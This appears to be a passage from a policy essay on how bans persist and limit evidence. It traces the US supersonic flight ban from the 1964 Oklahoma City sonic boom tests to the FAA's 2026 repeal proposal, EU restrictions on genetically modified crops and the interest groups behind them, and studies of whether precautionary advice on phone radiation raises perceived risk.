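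From February to July 1964, military jets produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports that almost 3,000 adults were interviewed three times. Interviewers presented the questions as a general survey about living in the area, so that people would not exaggerate or hide their views on the booms.

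| Period in 1964 | Average boom under the flight path | Seriously annoyed | Could live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 to April 19 | 1.13 psf | 37% | Over 90% |
| April 20 to June 14 | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| June 15 to July 25 | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

The booms grew stronger as the months passed, so the survey cannot separate the effect of stronger booms from that of longer exposure. Borsky thought the strength of the booms mattered most. If longer exposure mattered more, acceptance would probably have kept falling with further flights, even if the booms had grown no stronger.

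Opinions about the project also made a large difference. By the end, 92% of those who thought the airliner was essential, the local booms were necessary and the damage was imaginary said they could live with the booms, compared with 57% of those with the opposite views. Almost a third of residents had a personal or family connection to aviation, although Borsky found that this did not seem to bias their answers. The jets never flew at night, when an airline might want to operate and people would be trying to sleep.

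Over 40% of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes, but engineers found no significant damage in the test houses they had fitted with instruments. Residents made 9,594 complaints of damage to buildings and filed 4,629 formal claims, according to We Are The Mighty's *That time the Air Force bombarded Oklahoma City with sonic booms*. The Air Force paid about 6% of the claims. Grubb, Van Zandt and Bockholt (1967) found in *Report on Data Retrieval and Analysis of USAF Sonic Boom Claims Files* that it paid up to 47% in cities where it flew B-58 bombers. They warned that these decisions were largely subjective, so the payment rates are a poor guide to how much damage the booms did.

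The agency had never asked the city council or any other elected body for permission, according to Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms*. The study cost just over $1 million and led to seven lawsuits. Benson writes that officials had planned another long test over a different city, this time with night flights, but after the reaction in St. Louis and Oklahoma City they never held it. Years before any ban, public anger had stopped a test that would have supplied some of the evidence regulators later said they lacked.

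### The 1973 rule and its stated reason

Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, after a long fight over its cost, noise and possible effects on the upper atmosphere. Two years later the FAA barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States without special authorization.

The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes repealing the ban, recounts the agency's original reasons for it. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of exposure to sonic booms, and nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce a limit. The agency said it meant to protect people from booms and had no objection to speed itself. It also thought aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it created the special permits partly to let someone demonstrate this.

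The permits were an attempt to keep the ban from blocking the research needed to lift it, but they could not settle how much noise is acceptable. The Oklahoma City survey had already shown that about a quarter of residents would reject eight booms a day at a known strength. A better survey might have changed that figure, but someone would still have had to decide whether the people who objected should put up with the noise so that airline passengers could save a few hours.

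### Revisions that left the ban alone

For the next half century, the FAA mostly worked on a different problem, the noise of supersonic aircraft near airports. In 1990 it proposed holding them to the same takeoff and landing limits as ordinary jets. It withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research.

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead in developing standards for civil supersonic aircraft. The agency proposed noise limits for takeoff and landing in 2020, and in January 2021 it simplified the application for special permits. It then set the 2020 proposal aside to work on a common standard through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation rules. An ICAO committee endorsed takeoff and landing noise limits in February 2025. ICAO does not expect to finish a noise standard for supersonic cruising until 2031.

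These efforts would not have changed the speed limit over land, but they mattered to manufacturers because US law requires the FAA to set noise rules for an aircraft before it certifies the design. A company planning a supersonic airliner in 2015 could not know how quiet the plane had to be at the airport, or whether it could ever fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles.

The agency had a good reason to work through ICAO, since an airliner that meets only American rules is hard to sell abroad. But reaching international agreement meant waiting for many other governments.

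### A limit that avoids the old question

On February 10, 2025, Boom Supersonic flew its small XB-1 test aircraft faster than sound over California, under a special permit, without a boom reaching the ground. On June 6 that year, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard. The FAA's proposal, announced on June 30, 2026, would let an operator fly faster than Mach 1 if it showed that its booms would never exceed 0.11 psf on the ground, about a fifteenth of the average boom in the last weeks of the Oklahoma City test.

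The FAA expects the first operators to meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. Benson gives its speed as about 659 miles an hour in the cold air above 40,000 feet and 768 at sea level on a mild day. As a shock wave descends into warmer air, it speeds up and its path curves upward. If the aircraft is flying slowly enough, the wave turns back up before it reaches the ground.

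In still air, the wave's path slopes down at an angle θ, where cos θ = *a*/*V*, *V* is the speed of the aircraft and *a* is the speed of sound at the height the wave has reached. As the wave descends, *a* rises, and the path becomes level where *a* equals *V*. The boom therefore misses the ground if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. With Benson's figures, the aircraft must stay below 768 miles an hour, or about Mach 1.17 at cruising altitude. Pilots would need to fly somewhat slower than that to allow for wind, high ground and forecast errors. People below might hear a low rumble, which NASA compared with background street noise.

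This is a modest gain in speed. Leaving out the climb and descent, a 2,500-mile flight takes about 4 hours 20 minutes at 575 miles an hour and would take just under 3 hours 30 minutes at Mach 1.1. At Mach 2, the speed of the Anglo-French airliner Concorde, it would take less than 2 hours, but Mach cutoff works only at much lower speeds.

The FAA took the 0.11 figure from a NASA flight study of Mach cutoff and a 1980 government study of faint Concorde booms in New England. It chose a level at which the boom had effectively disappeared because it still lacked the data to say how much of a boom people would tolerate. The proposal permits only flights with effectively no boom and leaves the question of tolerance unanswered, as it was in 1973.

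The proposal does not regulate focus booms, the louder bursts an aircraft can make when it accelerates or turns sharply, because they are brief and affect a small area. Anyone could comment on the proposal, but the eight listening sessions the agency held while preparing it were for manufacturers and trade associations.

Environmental groups object mainly to how much fuel supersonic aircraft use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary jets on the same routes. Exhaust released at their higher cruising altitudes may also damage the ozone layer. A limit on overpressure addresses neither problem. Supporters answer that cleaner fuels could cut the emissions, but those fuels are scarce, and aircraft that need several times as much would use up the supply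 faster.

The ban is still in force. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) promised a second proposal, on takeoff and landing noise, later that year and said the agency aimed to make both rules final by mid-2027. The Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight whenever no boom reaches the ground. A statute would be harder for a later administration to reverse than an agency rule, which it could start to undo without Congress.

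### The X-59 and the survey still to come

NASA is preparing to collect the evidence that regulators lacked in 1973. Its X-59 is shaped to keep shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground hear something much softer than a normal sonic boom. The aircraft first flew in October 2025. In June 2026 it first exceeded the speed of sound and then reached its planned test conditions of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Ryan, 2026, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*). That autumn it completed six flights in one week (NASA, 2026).

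NASA took ownership of the X-59 from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on November 18, according to Ryan (2026), in *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*. The aircraft had made 41 flights by late October. NASA will next measure its noise over California in different weather, and only then fly it over several American communities and ask residents what they think, as interviewers did in Oklahoma City in 1964.

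The results could support a limit higher than 0.11 psf, which could allow much faster flights over land. The current proposal would not permit booms above that limit, however soft they sound, because the FAA wants more research on whether the design would work for a commercial aircraft.

### What evidence was missing

NASA kept studying sonic booms for decades under the ban. The ban applies only to civil aircraft, so NASA and the armed forces never needed the FAA's permission. In 2003 a joint government and industry team flew a Northrop F-5E fighter with a reshaped nose and proved that an aircraft's shape can soften its boom. In 2018 NASA used diving fighter jets to make quiet thumps over Galveston, Texas, and surveyed the people who heard them.

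The data behind the 0.11 limit are also old. One of the two studies dates from 1980, and NASA flew the tests for the other in 2012. The FAA could probably have proposed something like the present rule ten years earlier, at least for a small number of test flights. Boom Supersonic's flight was a private company's demonstration of physics that was already well understood. A presidential order seems to have mattered more than any new finding.

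Regulators lacked a study of how people react to quieter booms over weeks or months of ordinary life. Such a study required an aircraft that could make these booms on demand over a city, and NASA did not order one until 2018, when it gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth about $250 million. The delay after the 2003 flights had more to do with money and priorities than with the law.

There is more evidence that the ban limited research by companies. The FAA has issued only four special permits for supersonic flight since 1973, and the first, for the rocket plane SpaceShipOne, came thirty years after the ban. The others went to a Gulfstream business jet in 2010, Boom Supersonic in 2024 and Hermeus, for an unmanned aircraft, in 2026. Each permit covers a single aircraft in a limited test area, which is enough to try out a design but not to learn how a city's residents would respond to daily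 flights. Companies could have paid for their own survey, but a good result would have helped every competitor, and the FAA had not promised to act on it.

A company would also have needed a city willing to take part. After 1964, that was a serious obstacle with or without a ban.

Whether the ban meets the test for hardening depends on how fast the aircraft flies. For flights slow enough to use Mach cutoff, the stated reason for the ban had lapsed by 2012 at the latest, but the ban stayed in force. For faster flights the reason still holds, because nobody has established how loud a boom people should have to accept. The original rule could have limited the boom instead of the speed, but in 1973 regulators had no reliable way to check compliance.

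### Concorde and the cost of fuel

Even perfect noise data might not have produced a supersonic airline industry. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France operated it commercially, with 14 aircraft between them. It could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, where the American ban did not apply. No company has brought a successor into service since then, even for ocean routes.

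Fuel is a large part of the explanation. If fuel makes up a quarter of the cost of an ordinary flight, an aircraft that burns five times as much will cost twice as much to fly, even if other costs stay the same. Airlines had doubts early on. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, a few months before the FAA's ban became final and well before that autumn's jump in oil prices. But the FAA had already proposed the ban, so the airlines may have taken it into account.

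The ban could also have made ocean routes less profitable. Suppose an airliner costs $20 billion to develop. The manufacturer has to recover $200 million on each aircraft if it sells 100, but only $40 million if it sells 500. The ban reduced the number of aircraft that airlines could use by closing routes across the United States. A design that lost money over the Atlantic alone might have made money if it could also have flown those routes.

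Nobody knows how many supersonic aircraft airlines would have bought without the ban. But the North Atlantic was probably the best supersonic market in the world, because it had rich passengers on both sides and the route was mostly over water, and Concorde never recovered its development costs there. High operating costs would probably have kept supersonic travel rare even without the ban, though perhaps not as rare as it has been.

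### Solar geoengineering, where the experiments stopped

Supersonic researchers could keep working, but solar geoengineering is closer to a case in which the research itself stopped. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles in the stratosphere. In 2010 the member countries of the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should not go ahead until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small studies in a controlled setting. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States does not belong to the convention.

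Researchers at Harvard University planned to release at most a couple of kilograms of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the organizers called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without flying the balloon.

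That same year the city council of Alameda, California, refused to let scientists studying how to brighten clouds resume spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's own consultants had found no health risk. In 2025 Florida went further and made it a felony to release substances into the air in order to change the weather, the temperature or the intensity of sunlight.

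These decisions fit the definition of evidence starvation better than the supersonic ban does. Governments asked for a scientific basis, and then local opposition or the law stopped experiments that could have supplied a small part of it. Releasing a few kilograms of particles can show how they clump together or react with ozone, but not how a global program would affect the monsoon. Scientists can learn something about that from computer models and from volcanoes such as Pinatubo, which cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius after it erupted in 1991.

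Opponents of supersonic flight and geoengineering also object for different reasons. People in Oklahoma City disliked the sonic booms, and a quieter aircraft might have satisfied them. Many critics of geoengineering worry that successful experiments would make governments more willing to use it, or less willing to cut emissions, so better data will not reassure them.

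## Groups that gain from a ban and defend it: genetically modified crops in the EU

A ban can also last because it has a constituency, an organized group that gains from it and defends it. Some constituencies exist before a ban and lobby for it, but a ban can also create them. For example, a company that builds a pesticide factory because farmers are not allowed to plant insect-resistant crops will lose customers if the ban is lifted, whatever its managers originally thought of the ban.

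The EU approved no new genetically modified crops from October 1998 until 2004. It has since approved dozens for import, but European farmers grow almost none. Economists have often blamed lobbying by groups that profit from keeping the crops out, but it is much easier to show who gained than to show that their lobbying caused the restrictions.

### Why a small group can outlobby a large one

Suppose a ban adds €2 a year to the food bill of each of 400 million people and earns ten companies €40 million a year each. Consumers lose €800 million a year and the companies gain €400 million, so the ban does more harm than good in money terms. But hardly any consumer will campaign against the ban to save €2 a year, while each company could spend €5 million a year on lobbying and still gain €35 million. Ten companies can also check that all of them are contributing to the lobbying, which 400 million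 people cannot do.

GM crops fit this pattern fairly well. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) points out that farm commodities make up a small share of consumer spending. Many people would therefore not notice the savings from a cheaper crop.

Few politicians will defend a law by saying that it makes a company richer, but *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes an alliance that gives them a better reason. American Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures brought them customers. The two groups did not have to meet or agree about anything else. Regulators were also content, because the closing rule was easy to administer.

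Yandle thought such rules would be hard to repeal because their supporters had fought an expensive political battle to get them. He expected reform mainly when a rule's value to the businesses it protected changed. AT&T, for example, had less reason to defend its telephone monopoly once microwave and satellite technology offered more room for growth than its wired network.

The theory is easy to overuse because almost every regulation makes money for someone. A company that profits from a ban did not necessarily cause it. Better evidence would be lobbying that demonstrably changed votes, or a policy that changed when the companies' interests changed but public opinion did not.

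A ban also reduces the number of people with a reason to oppose it. Developers of GM crops have moved research from the EU to countries with more accommodating rules, taking jobs and expertise with them, according to *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015). The scientists and managers who left would have been natural advocates for approval. European farmers who have never grown a GM crop don't lose one to the ban, so they have less reason to protest than American farmers would if their government banned the crops.

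### The halt of 1998 to 2004

Since 1990, EU law had required approval before anyone released a GM organism into the environment or put it on the market. The EU approved more than ten GM products by October 1998 and then stopped granting approvals. The count comes from the USTR's *First Submission of the United States* (2004), the American government's opening brief in the trade dispute described below.

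No law suspended approvals of genetically modified crops in the EU, so the moratorium was de facto. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, explains how it worked. National governments kept asking applicants for more information, and applications stalled at various stages. Even when a product got through the whole EU procedure, the national authority responsible for final consent sometimes did not give it.

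The halt had already begun when governments set a condition for lifting it. In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers agreed on a revision of the 1990 law, but Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said it did not go far enough. The five declared that they would try to have new approvals suspended until there were full draft rules on labeling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain.

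The EU adopted a stricter approval law in 2001 and the labeling and tracing rules in September 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004. California tied its reactor ban to a federal decision it could not control, but these five governments had set a condition that they and their EU partners could meet by passing a law, and they did so in four years. The general halt therefore did not harden into a permanent ban under the test set out earlier, although much of its effect on farming outlasted it.

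The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. The EU replied that approvals had only slowed down. In 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium had been in force when the panel was set up in August 2003. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the moratorium resulted from what five member states, the European Commission (the EU's executive), or both did or failed to do.

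The panel classed the moratorium as a decision to delay approvals, not as a health measure. WTO rules require a government to base a health measure on a risk assessment. The EU therefore did not have to prove that GM crops in general were dangerous, and the panel did not have to decide whether they were. As Wüger had foreseen, the complainants were left arguing about delay after approvals had already resumed.

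The panel was harder on individual countries. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed nine bans on products that the EU had already approved. EU law allowed such bans provisionally if new information suggested a danger. The panel found that none of the nine was based on a proper risk assessment, although there was enough evidence to do one. The EU's scientific committees had not found the bans justified, but the Commission did not take the countries to court.

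### Why European farmers grow almost no GM crops

After 2003, the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, assessed each crop. If it gave a favorable opinion, the Commission drafted an approval and national governments voted on it. Approval needed a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

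Governments held 118 votes on 50 GM crops between 2003 and 2015, and only one produced a qualified majority. Smart and colleagues found that the best predictor of a government's vote was which country it represented. The type of crop, its modified trait and its intended use made no apparent difference. When governments voted a second time, at a higher level, Austria and Croatia always opposed approval and the Netherlands always supported it.

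Germany, France and Italy together had about 41% of the EU's population at the time, so they and any fourth country could deadlock a vote by denying the proposal its majority. At least two of the three would have had to change their votes for a majority to support growing GM crops, according to a summary of the study in Seed World, a trade magazine.

When EU governments could not agree to approve or reject a GM crop, the Commission could approve it alone. By 2015 the EU had allowed 61 GM crops for import and processing but only one for cultivation, compared with 115 for cultivation in the United States. Deadlock alone therefore does not explain why EU farmers grow so few GM crops, since governments deadlocked over imports too.

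According to *Cultivation Restrictions for Genetically Modified Plants* (Winter, 2016), part of the reason is that the Commission was reluctant to use its power to approve crops, and when it did approve one, the countries that had opposed it imposed their own bans.

GM imports may have fared better than GM cultivation because more European farmers had a stake in them. Livestock farmers in Europe depend on imported soybeans, so they and their feed suppliers lose money if the EU refuses a GM variety that exporters already grow. Few European farmers lost as much from having no GM seed to plant.

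In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make its members agree on GM crops and passed a law that lets each country restrict or ban the cultivation of an approved crop on its own territory. While a company's application is pending, a country can ask the company to exclude its territory from the application. If the company refuses, the country can impose a restriction after giving the Commission a chance to comment. By early October 2015, at least fifteen countries had opted out.

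The 2015 law lets a country restrict GM crops for reasons that include land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, and keeping GM material out of other crops. The country no longer has to cite new evidence of danger, as it did under the provisional bans, though its measures must still be proportionate. These restrictions have no end date and no stated finding that would lift them. The provisional bans had led to little assessment of the risks used to justify them, and the law let governments replace them with open-ended bans that did not depend on those risks.

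This could count as hardening, since a temporary safety measure became an open-ended ban. But the governments made the change openly, through a law that the EU debated for years, and voters could reasonably share their new reasons. A country that prefers farming without GM crops no longer has to claim that it has found a new hazard.

### Who gained from the restrictions

Pesticide makers had a financial interest in restrictions on GM crops, because farmers who plant insect-resistant seed buy less insecticide. Zilberman and colleagues report that such changes worldwide had cut sales of farm chemicals by about 10% around 2000. Many of the chemical companies that lost sales were European, while most of the companies selling GM seed were American. A European government that restricted GM crops therefore protected some of its own manufacturers at the expense of foreign ones.

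Zilberman and colleagues also rate each group's political influence, but these ratings are assumptions, not measurements of lobbying. A company that loses from GM crops is likely to lobby against them, but its losses are not evidence that any government refused a crop because of that lobbying.

There is more direct evidence that producers of GM-free food think they benefit from a ban. When the lower house of the Swiss parliament voted in 2021 to extend the country's moratorium, VLOG, the German association for GM-free food, welcomed the vote in *Switzerland extends moratorium*. Its managing director called the decision good news for the whole European GM-free sector and said it would make trade in Swiss specialties more secure.

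GM-free producers benefit most when GM food is on sale but GM crops are not grown nearby. If no GM food existed anywhere, nobody would pay extra for a GM-free label, but if neighbouring farms grew GM crops, pollen or shared machinery could contaminate the harvest. The EU comes close to these ideal conditions because it allows GM imports but grows almost no GM crops. Organic farmers benefit in a similar way, because they are not allowed to use GM crops and would bear some of the cost of keeping them out of their harvests if their neighbours grew them.

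Retailers have been divided. Some avoid GM products because they fear protests outside their stores, and they gain if their competitors cannot sell these products either. But in the 2021 Swiss debate, Migros, the country's largest retailer, argued for easier approval of some gene-edited plants, while Tegut, its German subsidiary, rejected them.

Farmers could also support or oppose a ban. GM seed can lower their costs and raise their yields, but if everyone plants it, the larger harvest pushes down prices.

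Environmental groups are the Baptists in Yandle's terms. Most gain more influence than money from the restrictions, though a long public fight can also bring them members and donations. They objected publicly and would have done so without the pesticide industry, so their objections are not insincere just because some companies profited.

### How a brief scare could leave a lasting ban

A constituency for a ban can form even if nobody wanted the ban for commercial reasons at the start. Swinnen and Vandemoortele (2011) show this in *On Butterflies and Frankenstein* with a mathematical model of two countries that trade with each other. In each of two periods, each government decides whether to allow a cheap technology, such as GM crops, that consumers distrust. Each government tries to maximize the sum of consumer welfare, producer welfare and producers' political contributions, with extra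 weight on the contributions.

The cost of producing one unit is *bs*² + *a*(*s* − *s*′)², where *s* is the current standard, *s*′ is the standard in the previous period, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. The standard is high if the government bans the cheap technology and low if it allows the technology. The first term is the ordinary cost of production, which is greater under the high standard. The second is the one-time cost of changing methods, which is zero if the standard stays the same.

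Suppose a ton of conventional crops costs €100 to grow and a ton of GM crops costs €80, plus €10 a ton in the year a farmer switches. Two countries start with conventional crops. A food scare then makes people in one country slightly warier, and only that country bans GM crops in year 1.

| Cost of growing a ton | Country that bans GM crops in year 1 | Country that allows them in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
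| Year 1 | €100 | €90 |
| Year 2, if the country keeps its rule | €100 | €80 |
| Year 2, if the country reverses its rule | €90 | €110 |

In year 1 the farmers do not care which rule they get, because competition keeps prices equal to costs under both. Each government therefore follows its consumers, and a small difference in consumer opinion is enough for the two countries to choose different rules.

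By year 2 the scare has passed, and consumers in both countries want the cheaper crop. But if the first country lifts its ban, its farmers will pay €90 a ton and compete with imports that cost €80. They lobby to keep the ban because it keeps out the imports, and they succeed if the government gives their contributions enough weight. Farmers in the other country defend their own rule for a similar reason, since a ban would raise their costs to €110 while their rivals can supply conventional crops for €100.

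Swinnen and Vandemoortele think this may have happened in Europe. Mad cow disease and other food crises made Europeans more anxious about food in the late 1990s, just as GM crops were arriving. Before that, European and American rules had been developing in the same direction, and European farmers had been less opposed to the crops. The EU had approved both the Amflora potato, developed by the German company BASF, and a maize from the American company Monsanto, but Germany allowed the potato and banned the maize. That looks like protection of domestic producers, but it is only one example.

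The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody plans ahead. The farmers' disadvantage lasts only one period, while consumers would enjoy lower prices in every period after that. A government that looked ten years ahead might lift the ban and compensate farmers for one bad year. Real governments often think in the short term, but few are as shortsighted as the one in the model.

A more serious problem is that the ban in the model covers imported GM crops as well as domestic ones. The halt on new approvals from 1998 to 2004 roughly fits that description. Since then the EU has let in many GM crops that its own farmers cannot plant, so the restrictions on cultivation no longer shield those farmers from cheaper imports. If farmers supported the restrictions only because they limited foreign competition, they should have lost interest in them.

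### Whether governments simply followed the public

The main rival explanation is that Europeans disliked GM food and their governments listened. *Bootleggers and Baptists* does little to address this possibility. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* criticizes it for leaving out voters. That is slightly unfair, because Yandle does mention that voters might discover a regulation costs them more than it gives them, but he treats them mostly as an audience.

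FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005) reports that researchers at the University of British Columbia tied the EU's position to political reversals in countries such as France and the United Kingdom, and to worries about globalization and the power of multinationals. Many activists and consumers felt that nobody had asked them what should go into their food. Winter adds that attitudes differ with national culture and are more critical in Germany than in Spain, for instance.

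The voting record fits this account. Smart and colleagues found no sign that countries' votes depended on whether a GM crop was for planting or for import. If governments mainly wanted to protect particular industries, their votes should have differed between the two, since farmers, feed companies and pesticide makers have different stakes in each. Countries seem to have taken a position on GM crops in general and kept to it. But fixed national interests could also produce steady votes, so the data do not settle the question.

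Public opposition to GM crops also appears in research backed by companies that have good reason to play it down. In a 2021 Swiss survey for a platform that Syngenta and Bayer finance, 73% of respondents rejected GM crops and 79% wanted to extend the country's moratorium. Switzerland is not in the EU, but the result makes it hard to attribute all of Europe's resistance to lobbying.

Swinnen and Vandemoortele reply that consumers on both sides of the Atlantic tend to dislike GM food, yet only Europe restricted it heavily. They also note that American consumer and environmental rules were generally stricter than Europe's from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, so a lasting European preference for caution cannot explain the difference. The restrictions may also have partly shaped opinion, if people distrust a product because their government has banned it.

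Public opposition probably explains why the halt began and, in large part, why European farmers still grow so few GM crops. Organized interests better explain why the EU treats imports and cultivation so differently, since the public dislike of GM food found in surveys is no obvious reason to allow imports of GM animal feed.

### The 2026 exemption for gene-edited plants

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law on GM organisms also covered plants made with newer methods of altering genes, including genome editing. A Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law was unsuitable for many of these plants, partly because the edits can be hard to detect. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023.

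The European Parliament approved the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* on June 17, 2026. It covers plants whose DNA breeders have edited at chosen points, or to which they have added genes from plants that could crossbreed with them. The regulation took effect on July 16, but according to the European Commission, its main rules apply only from July 17, 2028. Edited plants remain under the old law until then.

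| Type of plant | What qualifies | Rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Changes that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding | Exempt from GM law once authorities confirm that the plant qualifies |
| Category 2 | More complex edits, and any meant to make a plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide | Still under GM law |
| Transgenic | Genes from species with which the plant cannot crossbreed | Still under GM law |

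A category 1 plant must stay within limits on the size and number of its genetic changes. *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026), a critical account, reports that the maximum number varies by species, from 40 in soybeans to 120 in wheat. Only the seed of a category 1 plant needs a label. Governments cannot ban the cultivation of category 1 plants, but they can still restrict category 2. Organic farmers may not use either category.

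AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* reports that supporters of the change included the main European associations of seed companies, pesticide makers and farmers. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth Europe and other groups opposed it, arguing that it would expose farmers and consumers to risks and make gene-edited food hard to avoid.

Syngenta and Bayer sell pesticides but also develop seed, and they had long wanted rules like these. This fits Yandle's expectation that companies will turn against a restriction when a new technology offers them more than the restriction does. Zilberman and colleagues had similarly suggested that chemical companies might oppose GM crops only until they could sell genetic technology themselves. Public opinion could also explain the change. In the 2021 Swiss survey, two-thirds of respondents found the newer techniques useful for farming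 after the pollsters described them, though critics called the description one-sided.

Voting rules also helped the new law by making its exemption hard to stop. In 2024 the Parliament had demanded labels and a ban on patents for these plants, but it gave up both demands in negotiations with national governments. Members who wanted to restore them in June 2026 needed 361 votes, an absolute majority of all 720 seats, and only 663 members were present. Some amendments failed narrowly, according to Meunier. A similar requirement for a large majority had earlier made it hard for governments to approve GM crops.

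The exemption leaves the older restrictions on transgenic plants in place. The regulation's preamble states that these plants might carry particular risks and that nothing suggests their rules need to change at present. The EU made this new, short decision while concentrating on other plants.

It may also make the older rules harder to change. Seed companies can now pursue many useful traits through category 1, so they have less reason to spend money and goodwill on a fight over transgenic crops. Crops with traits that require a gene from an unrelated species will still need approval under the old law before European farmers can grow them, and any member state will still be able to ban their cultivation.

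## Whether banning or labelling a technology makes it look more dangerous

When the Swiss parliament extended its moratorium on GM crops in 2013 and 2017, it cited public hostility to them. If the moratorium had made people more hostile, parliament was partly responding to an effect of its own law.

According to the signaling hypothesis, people who see a restriction on a technology infer that officials know of a danger. They then think the technology is riskier than before, which makes them more willing to support the restriction. Lusk (2014), in *Might consumers interpret GMO labels as a warning label?*, quotes a version of the first claim from Cass Sunstein, who had overseen regulation under President Obama. Sunstein expected that if the government required labels on GM food, many shoppers would suspect that officials and scientists thought something was wrong with it.

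Banning or labelling a technology could just as plausibly make it look less dangerous. People may worry less once someone is controlling it, or once a label lets them avoid it.

### How much a ban should tell people

A ban is strong evidence of danger only to people who think their government rarely bans things without good reason. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and believes that officials ban 90% of dangerous technologies and 30% of harmless ones. After hearing of a ban, this person should raise the estimate to 25%, since 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. If the person instead believes that officials ban 80% of harmless technologies, the estimate should rise only to 11%.

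The same ban should also count as evidence only once. If the first person treats a renewal as new evidence of the same strength, their estimate rises from 25% to 50%. That would be a mistake if legislators renewed the ban only because voters were worried, since nobody would have learned anything new about the technology.

### Precautions against mobile phone radiation

The best-known experiments concern the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. Health authorities have found no convincing evidence of harm below the legal limits, but many still advise people to reduce their exposure. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether such precautions reassure or alarm people.

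In the first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria read a short text that mentioned a debate about the risks and reported that an international commission considered existing limits adequate. Some read nothing more about protection. Others also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some areas. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

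People who read about a precaution felt more threatened on average. The difference was statistically significant for the school and Swiss versions and just missed significance for the other. Half of the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, which had no detectable effect. People therefore seemed to respond more to what authorities did or proposed than to explicit statements of doubt, although the single sentence about doubt may have been too weak to have an effect.

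The second experiment, with 84 people, described a milder precaution, giving residents a say in where masts go. The description lowered trust in public health protection but did not significantly change how threatened people felt. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Later results were weaker. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* repeated the experiment in several countries and found only partial support for the idea that precautions raise perceived risk, but no sign that they reassure people. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) pooled the suitable experiments and found that precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.14 standard deviations and of masts by 0.18. With effects of that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about precautions would rate the risk higher than one who had not about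 54 or 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The pooled effect for electromagnetic fields in general was similar but not statistically significant.

In Böhmert's own experiments, the advice did not make people more anxious, nor did it make them more likely to report symptoms when researchers pretended to expose them to a wireless signal.

Rewording the advice did not remove the effect. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) surveyed 1,717 people in Australia and tried explaining why authorities gave the advice and why the measures worked. Neither explanation lowered perceived risk, and explaining why the measures worked even made phones seem more dangerous to use without them. But the study did not confirm that people take the advice as a sign of a real risk, according to KIT (2016), the German university where Boehmert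 worked, so people may worry more for some other reason. Simply bringing up the subject may be enough, since in one experiment described in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (2018), brochures about electromagnetic fields tended to raise concern whether or not they mentioned precautions.

The most careful recent test found little evidence that precautionary advice makes a technology look more dangerous. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) registered their predictions in advance and surveyed 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. About half read only basic information about phone radiation and 5G, while the rest also read six precautionary tips, such as keeping calls short. In Germany, the tips raised the average rating of how dangerous phones are without precautions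 from 3.21 to 3.56 out of 7. They did not change the other measures of risk or trust in Germany, or any measure in Greece.

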